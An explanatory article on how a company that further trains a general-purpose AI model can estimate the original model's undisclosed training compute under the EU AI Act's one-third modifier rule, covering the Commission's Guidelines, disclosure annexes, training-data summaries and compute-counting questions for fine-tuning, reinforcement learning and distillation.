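# Estimating an AI Model's Undisclosed Training Compute Under the EU's One-Third Rule for Modifiers

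## The one-third rule and why the original model's compute matters

Under the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a firm that builds a language model is its provider and has a set of legal duties. If another company trains that model further on its own documents and offers the result to customers in the European Union, it has to decide whether it is now a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, hereafter the Guidelines) give the rule of thumb that the company becomes a provider if its additional training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The company can count its own computation, but developers often do not publish theirs, and without that number the company cannot calculate the fraction.

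### Terms

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Developers feed the model text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the parameters change slightly with each batch until the model predicts the next token well. Pre-training is the long first run on a very large body of data, which builds the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training on a smaller and more selective dataset to fit the model to a task or style.

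A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide to these rules by the law firm CMS, mistakenly expands FLOP as operations per second.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list those tasks, so it uses an indicative criterion (paragraph 17). A model meets the criterion if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The definition still depends on the model's actual abilities, so a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but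 is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to a class with stricter rules, models with systemic risk. These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its compute.

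A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges and wherever it is based. A modifier is a company that changes the model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. The distinction is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's interface and never holds its weights (parameters). The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and says that control over the weights may be a factor.

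### The rule and the test behind it

Recital 97 of the Act says that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the provider. To fill this gap, the Commission drew on its Blue Guide, the handbook on EU product law, which says that a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. Paragraph 62 of the Guidelines applies this idea to AI: a modifier becomes the provider of the resulting model only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

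That change can't be measured directly, so paragraph 63 gives an indicative criterion based on compute. The modification's training compute must exceed a third of the original model's.

Sources differ on how much weight the one-third threshold carries. The Guidelines treat it as evidence for the paragraph 62 test, and the Commission adds that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. The European Commission's own question-and-answer page is more categorical, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. According to CMS, a modifier becomes a provider when it crosses the threshold and also materially shifts the model's generality or raises systemic-risk concerns. The wording of paragraphs 62 and 63 best fits the first reading, in which the threshold is only evidence. On that reading, a modifier slightly above a third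 can still argue that little has changed, and one slightly below may still count as a provider. Modifiers can still check their compute against the threshold in advance, and an inquiry would presumably start there.

The Commission expects that a modification using a third of the original model's compute will change the model significantly, but it cites no experiments to support that fraction. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, it concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. The reasons it gives in paragraph 65 are for the duties that follow from such a change. Documentation is justified because the change may matter to authorities and to companies that build on the model. Copyright duties are relevant because that much training probably involved a significant amount of new data. And if the original model carries systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably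 foresee how such a large modification will affect that risk.

### Why the threshold is relative

In paragraph 66, the Commission explains why it set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's compute rather than a fixed number of FLOP for all modifications.

Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Let N be the number of parameters, D the tokens in the original training, and d the tokens in the modification. The original compute is then about k × N × D, and the modification compute about k × N × d, with the same constant k because every token passes through the same model. The ratio of modification compute to original compute is therefore about d/D, regardless of the model's size. By this estimate, a modification exceeds the one-third threshold if the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens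 as the original developer.

A fixed threshold would treat companies differently depending on the size of the model they modify. Further training on 100 billion tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute on a model with 100 billion parameters as on one with 1 billion, so training on the same amount of data could make one company a provider and not the other. The Commission wants equal treatment across model sizes. Small models have a lower threshold under its rule, but the Commission says modifying them also takes less compute, so the rule should not discourage anyone from working with them.

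The cancellation holds for plain further training of the whole model. If either company also uses compute for something else, such as generating synthetic training data, the compute per training token differs between the two, and the comparison has to be made in FLOP.

A relative threshold has a drawback: it depends on the original model's training compute, a figure that someone else holds. A modification that uses 10^23 FLOP exceeds the one-third threshold if the original model took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, since it is half of that, but not if the original took 10^24 FLOP, since it is then only a tenth. A modifier that cannot tell which case applies cannot tell whether it is a provider, however carefully it has logged its own compute.

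The uncertainty is harmless for most companies because they use far less than a third of the original compute. Suppose a developer pre-trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a customer fine-tunes it on 1 billion. The customer has used about one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute and would need 5,000 times as much data to reach the threshold. No plausible error in the original figure changes that result. The Commission acknowledges in paragraph 67 that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, calls it primarily forward-looking, and expects that more modifiers may become providers as they use more compute. Its question-and-answer page refers to "exceptional circumstances". The uncertainty is a real problem for companies that continue pre-training on a large scale or put heavy further training into a fairly small model.

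### What crossing the threshold means

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the consequences are moderate. Article 53 of the Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A modifier that becomes a provider has all four obligations, but only for its own contribution (paragraph 68). Its documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and summary cover the data used for it. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there. Modifiers that release their work under a free and open-source licence can have fewer obligations. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how developers on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face respond to the Act, notes that open-source models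 without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

The modifier's duties are much heavier when the original model carries systemic risk. Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the Guidelines, the modified model then also counts as a systemic-risk model, and its new provider takes on the duties of that class. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. The Commission limits the Article 53 documents to the modifier's own contribution, but does not state the same limit for these duties.

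The new provider must also notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the modification meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. A company planning a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends, so it needs a figure for the original model's compute at the planning stage. In the notification, the company must state the compute that triggered it, to two significant figures, and describe how it arrived at that figure, including any approximations it made where precise information was missing.

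Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to take measures as severe as recalling the model.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the enforcement date for model providers. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, still gives 2 August 2026 for fines on these providers. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission will evaluate models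 and conduct proceedings that may end in a fine.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but a modifier may not be able to rely on that later deadline. The Commission treats further development by the original provider as part of the same model, but applies different considerations when another company does the work. If the modification creates a new model with a new provider, the natural reading is that the new model has its own market date and does not inherit the original's deadline, though the Guidelines do not expressly settle the point.

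### Legal status and versions of the Guidelines

The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A modifier could use more than a third of the original compute, decline to take on a provider's duties, and defend that choice in court. But few companies will want to do this, because the Commission alone can enforce those duties and has said it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. CMS advises modifiers that stay below the threshold to record why, which is sensible even though the Guidelines are not binding.

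*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Commission can also change the Guidelines without involving anyone else, because they are non-binding. The Commission already revised the compute level in the definition of a general-purpose model to 10^23 FLOP between the public consultation of spring 2025 and the final text. It did so because it decided that some of its earlier reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

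There is no sign that the Commission has amended the text since. The publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no amendment. The only source of doubt is a Mayer Brown note of 30 July 2026, which dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. The note's description of the April guidelines matches the 2025 document, including the 10^23 threshold, the open-source exemptions and the enforcement dates. The July date most likely has the wrong year, and the April date may refer to a web page update. The ESM3 paper, which appeared in May 2026, also suggests that the text had not been amended by then, because it treats the language criterion in section 2.1 of the 2025 text as something the Commission has yet to revise.

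The document's internal cross-references are faulty. Paragraph 67 refers to the criterion "set out in paragraph 60", which is actually in paragraph 63, and paragraph 63 cites paragraph 115 for the meaning of training compute, which is in paragraph 118. These references are off by three, probably because three continuations of bulleted lists (now paragraphs 21, 42 and 59) were numbered as separate paragraphs.

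### The order of decision

Paragraphs 63 and 64 of the Guidelines together set a fixed order of steps, with paragraph 64 covering modifiers that don't know the original model's training compute. A modifier that knows this figure compares a third of it with the compute used for the modification. A modifier that doesn't know the figure has to estimate it, and the Guidelines include an annex on methods. The modifier uses a placeholder threshold only if it cannot be expected to know the figure and also cannot estimate it. The placeholder is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

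A modifier may use the placeholder only if it cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The European Commission's example of a figure that a modifier cannot be expected to know is one that the original provider has not communicated. The provider's silence alone is not enough, because the modifier may still be able to estimate the figure. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which answers companies' questions about the law, repeats both conditions. A modifier also cannot ignore a figure it has been given because the placeholder would suit it better. Paragraph 64 sets no standard for how hard a company must try before concluding that an estimate is impossible.

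## What the original provider must disclose, and to whom

The AI Act requires the original provider to record the model's training compute for the authorities, but does not require the provider to publish the figure or share it with other companies. An original provider can therefore meet every disclosure duty in the Act without telling a modifier how much compute was used to train the original model.

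### The two annexes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the provider's duties. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, only on request. The AI Office can also request it on behalf of national authorities. The provider must also give information to downstream providers, meaning companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The Act's annexes list the minimum contents of both the documentation and the information for downstream providers.

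artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Annex XI*, the list for the authorities, overlaps a good deal with the list for downstream providers on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. Both cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats. Both also cover the type, provenance and curation of the training data. Annex XII adds some practical items, such as software versions and the maximum size of inputs.

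Annex XI requires the number of data points, the computational resources used for training (with the number of floating-point operations as its example), the training time, the energy consumption and the design of the training process. Annex XII requires none of these, so a downstream provider learns how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, and training compute depends on both.

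Annex XII sets only a minimum. Article 53 also requires that the information enable downstream providers to comply with their own obligations under the Act. A modifier could argue that this includes the compute figure, because without that figure it can't tell whether it has a provider's obligations. The argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. Article 53 protects trade secrets, and a developer will probably claim that its training compute is one. The duty is also owed only to companies that build AI systems, whereas the Guidelines count a company as a modifier whether or not it puts the model into a system. A company that fine-tunes a model and only distributes the result may therefore have no right to the Annex XII information.

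### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and use it to demonstrate compliance. Its transparency chapter turns the annexes into a questionnaire, the *Model Documentation Form*, with columns marking which recipients get each item. The table lists the form's fields relevant to training compute alongside the two annexes.

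| Item | Annex XI | Annex XII | Form: AI Office | Form: national authorities | Form: downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | General description | General description | General description |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Yes | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Data type and provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points | Yes | No | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
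| Training compute | Yes | No | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Yes | No | Days, and chip-days by type of chip | Range in months | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | No | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Design of the training process | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Office can get the compute figure and enough data to check it, using either the parameter and training token counts or chip-days. National authorities get only an order of magnitude, which would be too imprecise for the one-third rule. Depending on how the provider rounds, a form that gives 10^24 FLOP could stand for a true figure of 2 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^24. The threshold, one third of the true figure, would be twice as high in the second case.

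Annex XII seems to entitle downstream providers to the number of parameters, but the Form gives them only one of eight ranges. Some are narrow, such as 50 to 100 billion. Others span a factor of five (100 to 500 billion) or ten (500 million to 5 billion), and the top range covers everything above 1 trillion. By the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a downstream provider could still insist on the exact number. The original provider would presumably cite trade secrets again.

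Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to answer downstream providers' requests for additional information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The measure has the same trade-secret limit as Article 53 and does not bind companies that have not signed the Code. But a request takes little effort, and if the provider refuses, the modifier has written evidence that the provider has not communicated the figure. The Commission gives this as its example of when a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure.

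### The public training-data summary

Every provider of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must also publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. For text, the provider selects one of three ranges, which are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. It may instead give an approximate size in another unit. The Commission calls the ranges very broad and justifies them as a way to protect trade secrets. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and they have little need for an exact token count.

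The upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times the lower limit. Suppose a modifier trains a model from that band on another 100 billion tokens. Judged by the ratio of token counts, the modifier exceeds the one-third threshold only if the original developer used fewer than 300 billion tokens, and the band doesn't show whether it did.

The top band is useful to modifiers because it sets a minimum for the threshold. If the original developer trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, a third of that is more than 3.3 trillion, so a modifier that continues ordinary training on fewer than 3.3 trillion tokens is below the threshold. Many recent models are in this band. Maynard's blog post *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model with only 3 billion parameters.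 The band no longer distinguishes small models from frontier ones, as Maynard complains, but most modifiers only need to know that the original dataset was very large.

The floor is imperfect because providers report the size of the dataset after cleaning and before training, not the number of tokens the model processed. A developer that goes over the same data several times processes more tokens than the band indicates, which makes the floor safer, but one that stops before finishing a single pass processes fewer, so the floor may be too high. Modifiers that start from a later version of a model face another problem. Where a provider publishes separate summaries for versions built on the same original, each may cover only the data added for that version. A low band may then describe a small fine-tuning set, and the modifier has to follow the link to the original model's summary.

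Some models have no available summary. The 2027 deadline for older models explains some of the gaps, and other summaries may be late. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries by early December 2026, along with 46 other models that the lab thought needed one. Those 46 include GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released with open weights. The lab may have missed some summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes summaries as very hard to find, sometimes several links deep on pages unrelated to the model.

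### Open weights with undisclosed training data

A provider can publish a model's weights without publishing its training records. Article 53(2) exempts the providers of many open models from both sets of documentation. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The required information does not include the token count or the compute. In the Guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so it keeps the public summary mandatory.

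The exemption does not cover every model commonly called "open". A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of monthly users. Models that the provider charges for access to, and models with systemic risk, are also excluded. In all these cases the provider must give downstream providers the Annex XII information, even though the weights can be downloaded. This helps a modifier little, because it can already read most of the relevant items from the files.

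A modifier that has the model's weights can count the parameters exactly and work out how many are active, meaning used for each token. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, which are a small fraction of the total in a mixture-of-experts model because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The modifier can also measure its modification compute, because it runs that training itself, on chips it owns or rents. To estimate the original model's training compute, it still needs the number of tokens that model was trained on or, failing that, the number of chips used and how long they ran.

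For example, Mistral (2025) gives 41 billion active parameters and 675 billion in total for Mistral Large 3. The French developer now points new users to Mistral Large 4, but companies can still modify the older weights under their open-source licence (Apache 2.0). The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that Mistral trained the model on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. To complete an estimate, a modifier still needs either the token count or the length of the run. The first place to look is the model's documentation, which Mistral offers as a public download.

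The Form's parameter range can also mislead. For this model, the range is 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A company that had only that range and used it as the model's size in the calculation would overestimate the original compute, and therefore its own threshold, by a factor of 12 to 24. It could conclude that its modification was safely below a third of the original compute when it was well above.

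### Weights under a private licence

Some developers license their weights to particular customers without publishing them. The Guidelines treat copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market, so the provider's duties apply. The open-source exemption does not apply, and a customer that builds the model into an AI system is entitled to the Annex XII information.

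Technically, the modifier is in much the same position as with open weights. It can inspect the files, count the parameters and log its own training, but the files contain no record of the tokens or chip-hours used to train the original model. Its advantage is commercial, because it can ask for the training compute before signing a contract, when it has much more leverage than afterwards. A provider that would never publish the figure may be willing to give it to one customer under a confidentiality clause, or at least to confirm that a planned modification stays below the one-third threshold.

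### Fine-tuning through the original provider's API

Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and let customers fine-tune through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. The customer uploads data, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the tuned model through the same API. The customer usually knows how much data it uploaded and how many times the training went over it, but not the exact parameter count, the chips used or the running time. It may not know whether the service adjusts all the model's parameters or only a small set of added ones. So it may not know how much compute its own modification used, let alone how much was used to train the original model.

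Public information about closed models does not supply the missing figures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the Commission's template, which calls for data sizes only in ranges. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so a customer would not also have to trace a parent model's compute. OpenAI applies the same data disclosures to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so those releases do not get separate figures. Customers can request the AI Act documentation from OpenAI through a form, but the Code does not require that documentation to include token counts or compute.

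The token ratio can still settle many cases. Suppose a customer uploads 100 million tokens, the service trains on them three times, and the original model's summary puts its training data in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens. The customer has used 300 million tokens, less than one part in 33,000 of the original total, whatever the model's size. If the service trains only a small set of added parameters, each token takes less compute than in full training, so the true compute fraction is even lower. The shortcut fails for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores, because most of the tokens then come from the model and the customer may not be able to count them.

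It is also unclear whether the customer is the modifier. In footnote 12 of the Guidelines, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may decide this, and gives fine-tuning through an API as its example. The developer usually holds the weights before and after the fine-tuning and can withdraw the tuned model, which suggests that the developer is the modifier. If so, the tuned model is still the developer's own, there is no new provider, and the customer has no threshold to check.

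One could instead argue that the customer is the provider of the tuned model. The customer chooses the data and the purpose, and may sell the result under its own name. The definition of a provider also covers a company that has a model developed for it, and a customer that orders a heavily tuned model is in a similar position. The argument is stronger if the customer can download the tuned weights, since it then controls them too.

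If control of the weights were the main factor in deciding who the modifier is, the duty would at least fall on the company that has the compute figures. If the Commission decided that the customer was the modifier, the customer would have to ask the developer how much compute went into the original model and into the customer's own fine-tuning job.

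## Which computation counts

Two people with the same training records for a model can still give different figures for its training compute, because they may count different things. For example, Microsoft's language model phi-4 was trained partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that generating this data accounted for about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. An analyst who left out that computation would get a lower training compute figure, and therefore a lower threshold for modifiers, than one who included it.

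Annex A.1 of the Guidelines gives two definitions of training compute, and the model's class determines which one applies.

### The two definitions

For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model" (paragraph 118). For a systemic-risk model, it counts the cumulative compute used to train the model. Providers also use the cumulative figure to check whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

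The cumulative definition comes from recital 111 of the Act, which covers computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission considers a complete list impractical because methods vary and change quickly. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the cumulative figure is never smaller than the narrow one.

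The threshold for modifiers can therefore jump when the original model crosses the systemic-risk line. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. The cumulative total is 9 × 10^24, below the systemic-risk line, so the narrow definition applies and a modifier's threshold is a third of 8 × 10^24, or about 2.7 × 10^24. If the training were the same but generating the data had taken 3 × 10^24, the cumulative total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The Act would then presume systemic risk, and the threshold would be a third of that total, or about 3.7 × 10^24.

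The Commission defines training compute for models but does not say which definition applies to a modification. The natural reading is to use the same definition for the modification and the original model, since the ratio would otherwise mean little. A company modifying a model without systemic risk would then count only compute that directly contributes to its parameter updates, while a company modifying a systemic-risk model would also count other compute, such as that used to generate its private synthetic data.

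Published estimates may not match either definition exactly. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training (all training after pre-training) but not synthetic data generation, so its estimates are close to the narrow definition. If a systemic-risk model was trained on a lot of private synthetic data, the estimate is too low, and so is the threshold a modifier derives from it, though a low threshold errs on the side of caution.

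### What the cumulative figure includes

The table lists the European Commission's examples for cumulative compute, with its reasons where it gives any.

| Computation | Counts? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes | Finding the best samples required generating all of them |
| Training weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Yes | None |
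| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) | No | They do not enhance capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None |
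| Recomputing activations (a model's intermediate results) to save memory | No | None |

The computation used to generate discarded samples counts, so if a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 is included. Failed experiments are excluded, so if the developer abandons the whole dataset, none of the computation used to generate it counts.

The Commission says that providers need not count the items marked "No", which leaves them free to do so. Recomputing all activations takes roughly one extra forward pass (the calculation that produces a prediction) and raises the operations per token by about a third. Two providers with identical training runs could therefore report figures about a third apart while both following the Guidelines. A modifier that receives a figure from the original provider should ask which items it includes.

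A company that modifies a systemic-risk model may buy private synthetic training data from a vendor or generate it with a closed model through an API. The computation used to generate that data appears to count under the Commission's wording, but the company can't see how much data the vendor discarded or how large the closed model is, so its compute records may be incomplete.

Numerical precision does not affect the count. The Commission counts every operation equally, whether the chip stores each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits (paragraph 125). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a report by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains why this is reasonable. Halving the precision typically lets the same chip do twice as many operations per second, but models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally. A modifier that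 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training may therefore finish in half the time with the same modification compute.

### The JRC experts' test

The narrow definition depends on the meaning of "directly contributing", which the Guidelines don't explain. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase in their framework and give a test for it. Computation counts only if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. They reason that material tailored to one model at one moment is part of training that model, while a reusable dataset is a resource for any model.

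They illustrate the test with Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. In one late stage, the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, using the probabilities that an earlier version of the same model assigned to each answer. Calculating those probabilities changes no parameters, but the computation counts because the probabilities are useless for training any other model. Including it barely changes the total, since the whole stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and the model's training took about 4 × 10^25.

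The framework also lets developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute. Erben and colleagues argue that compute thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten. That argument is fair for a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, but weaker for the one-third rule, because leaving 20% out of the original model's compute figure lowers the modifier's threshold by 20%.

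Their report came from an expert pool that also advised the Commission on the Guidelines, so the test is a reasonable guide to the narrow definition. But the report does not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission departed from it on synthetic data. The experts would exclude reusable synthetic data even if it is private, partly to treat companies that generate data the same as companies that buy it. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports including such data, and the Commission followed the recital.

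### Merged and inherited weights

Many models start from another model's weights, and the European Commission includes the compute used to train those weights in the cumulative figure (paragraph 121). The same rule can't sensibly apply to modification compute, because every modifier starts from the original model's weights, and counting their training would put every modification above a third of the original's training compute.

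The inheritance rule matters for the original figure when the original model is itself a modified model. Suppose one company trains a base model with 10^24 FLOP, a second continues the training with 10^23, and a third modifies the second company's version with another 10^23. The third company's compute is about 9% of the original figure if that figure includes the inherited training, and 100% if it covers only the second company's work. The Commission states the inheritance rule only for cumulative compute, but including inherited training makes more sense for ordinary models too, because the earlier training produced the parameters that the third company is changing.

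Merging is harder to classify. A modifier can average the original's weights with those of another fine-tuned version, which takes almost no computation. Under the cumulative definition, the training behind the other version appears to count. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the compute unique to each version. Under that approach, merging in a version whose fine-tuning took 40% of the base model's compute would put the modifier above the threshold, even though the modifier did no training. The Guidelines do not specify how to treat such a merge when the original is an ordinary model.

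### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning is an inexpensive way to adapt a large model. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Suppose a layer's weights form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, which has about 16.8 million weights. The modifier adds to W the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 × 16 and the other 16 × 4,096, and trains only those two. Together they have 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the number in W.

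The saving in computation is much smaller than the saving in trained parameters. In ordinary training, each weight takes about 6 FLOP per token:

- The forward pass takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition.
- Passing the error back to the preceding layer takes another 2.
- Working out how to change the weight takes the last 2.

A frozen weight doesn't change, so training skips the last step for it. The error still has to pass back through the frozen weight to reach the added matrices in earlier layers, so each frozen weight takes 4 FLOP per token. Erben and colleagues give the same figure. With N frozen weights and n added parameters, the total per token is 4N + 6n. If n is 0.8% of N, the total is about 4.05N, roughly two thirds of the 6N needed for full fine-tuning.

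This affects only the modification compute, because the original developer will normally have trained all the weights. It also changes the token shortcut. If the original training used D tokens and the modification uses d, the modification exceeds a third of the original compute when 4Nd > 6ND/3, or d > D/2. To cross the threshold, a modifier using low-rank fine-tuning therefore needs about half as many tokens as the original developer used, instead of a third.

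Counting only the added parameters gives 6n, which in this example understates the modification compute by a factor of more than 80. Updating the added matrices requires calculations that run through the frozen weights, even though those weights do not change. Erben and colleagues therefore include training with partly frozen weights in the computation that counts.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning. The model generates practice answers and learns from how they are scored. It is hard to say whether the computation used to generate the answers counts, or only the training on them.

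Under the cumulative definition, the compute used to generate answers counts, including answers that are later discarded. These answers are normally private synthetic data. If a separate reward model scores them, the European Commission excludes the compute used to train that model. The Commission does not mention the compute used to run it, which seems to count under the general rule that includes everything contributing to capabilities.

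The narrow definition allows two readings. The strict reading counts only the passes that calculate and apply the updates as contributing directly. The broad reading also counts generation, because the answers have to come from the current model and the model would have nothing to learn from without them. The Erben and colleagues test supports the broad reading. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so a strict count would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

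The broad reading seems better, though the Commission has not settled the matter. The strict reading has some support, because the Commission mentions data generation only under the cumulative definition. But the two definitions would still differ under the broad reading, since reusable synthetic data would count only under the cumulative one.

For a language model, the gap between the strict and broad readings depends on how many generated answers the developer throws away. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N. If the developer trains on every answer, including generation raises the count from 6N to 8N per trained token. If it generates ten answers of equal length for each one it trains on, the count rises to 26N. A modification that comes to 10% of the original compute on the strict reading would then come to 43% on the broad one.

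Reinforcement learning can also affect the original figure, and its effect grows as developers spend more on post-training. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute at the time EU lawmakers drafted the Act. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for the related model R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

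These shares are probably too low for the reasoning models of late 2026. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and expected it could soon make up most of the total. At that rate, post-training compute would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to matching it within five months, after which the developer's overall compute budget would limit its growth. Few developers publish how much compute they use for each stage, so modifiers usually can't check the shares for a given model.

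The choice of reading moves the threshold by at most a fifth when reinforcement learning's share is 20%, but it can decide whether a modification exceeds the threshold when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. Suppose a developer of an ordinary model spends 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 10^24 on reinforcement learning, three quarters of it on generating answers. The original model's training compute is 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP on the strict reading, which excludes generating answers, and 2 × 10^24 on the broad reading, which includes it. The threshold is therefore about 4.2 × 10^23 or 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A modification that uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP of plain further training exceeds the threshold only on the strict reading.

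### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" (the European Commission calls it the parent model), often by matching the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Neither definition counts the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's figure. The Commission probably does count the compute used to run the teacher during distillation, because it excludes only the teacher's training, and Erben and colleagues would count it too.

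The student can therefore be much more capable than its counted compute suggests. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and related methods can achieve comparable capabilities with up to about ten times less compute. This is an upper estimate from experiments not designed to measure the saving. In one comparison the paper cites, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher.

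A distilled model's low compute figure gives its modifiers a low threshold. This matters little if the model took less compute because it is smaller, since modifying a small model also takes less compute. It matters more if the model took less compute because it learned from fewer tokens. Suppose two models have the same size and similar abilities, but one was trained from scratch and the other was distilled using a fifth as much compute. The distilled model's threshold is a fifth of the other's, so the same work can make the modifier a provider if they start from the distilled model but not if they start from the other.

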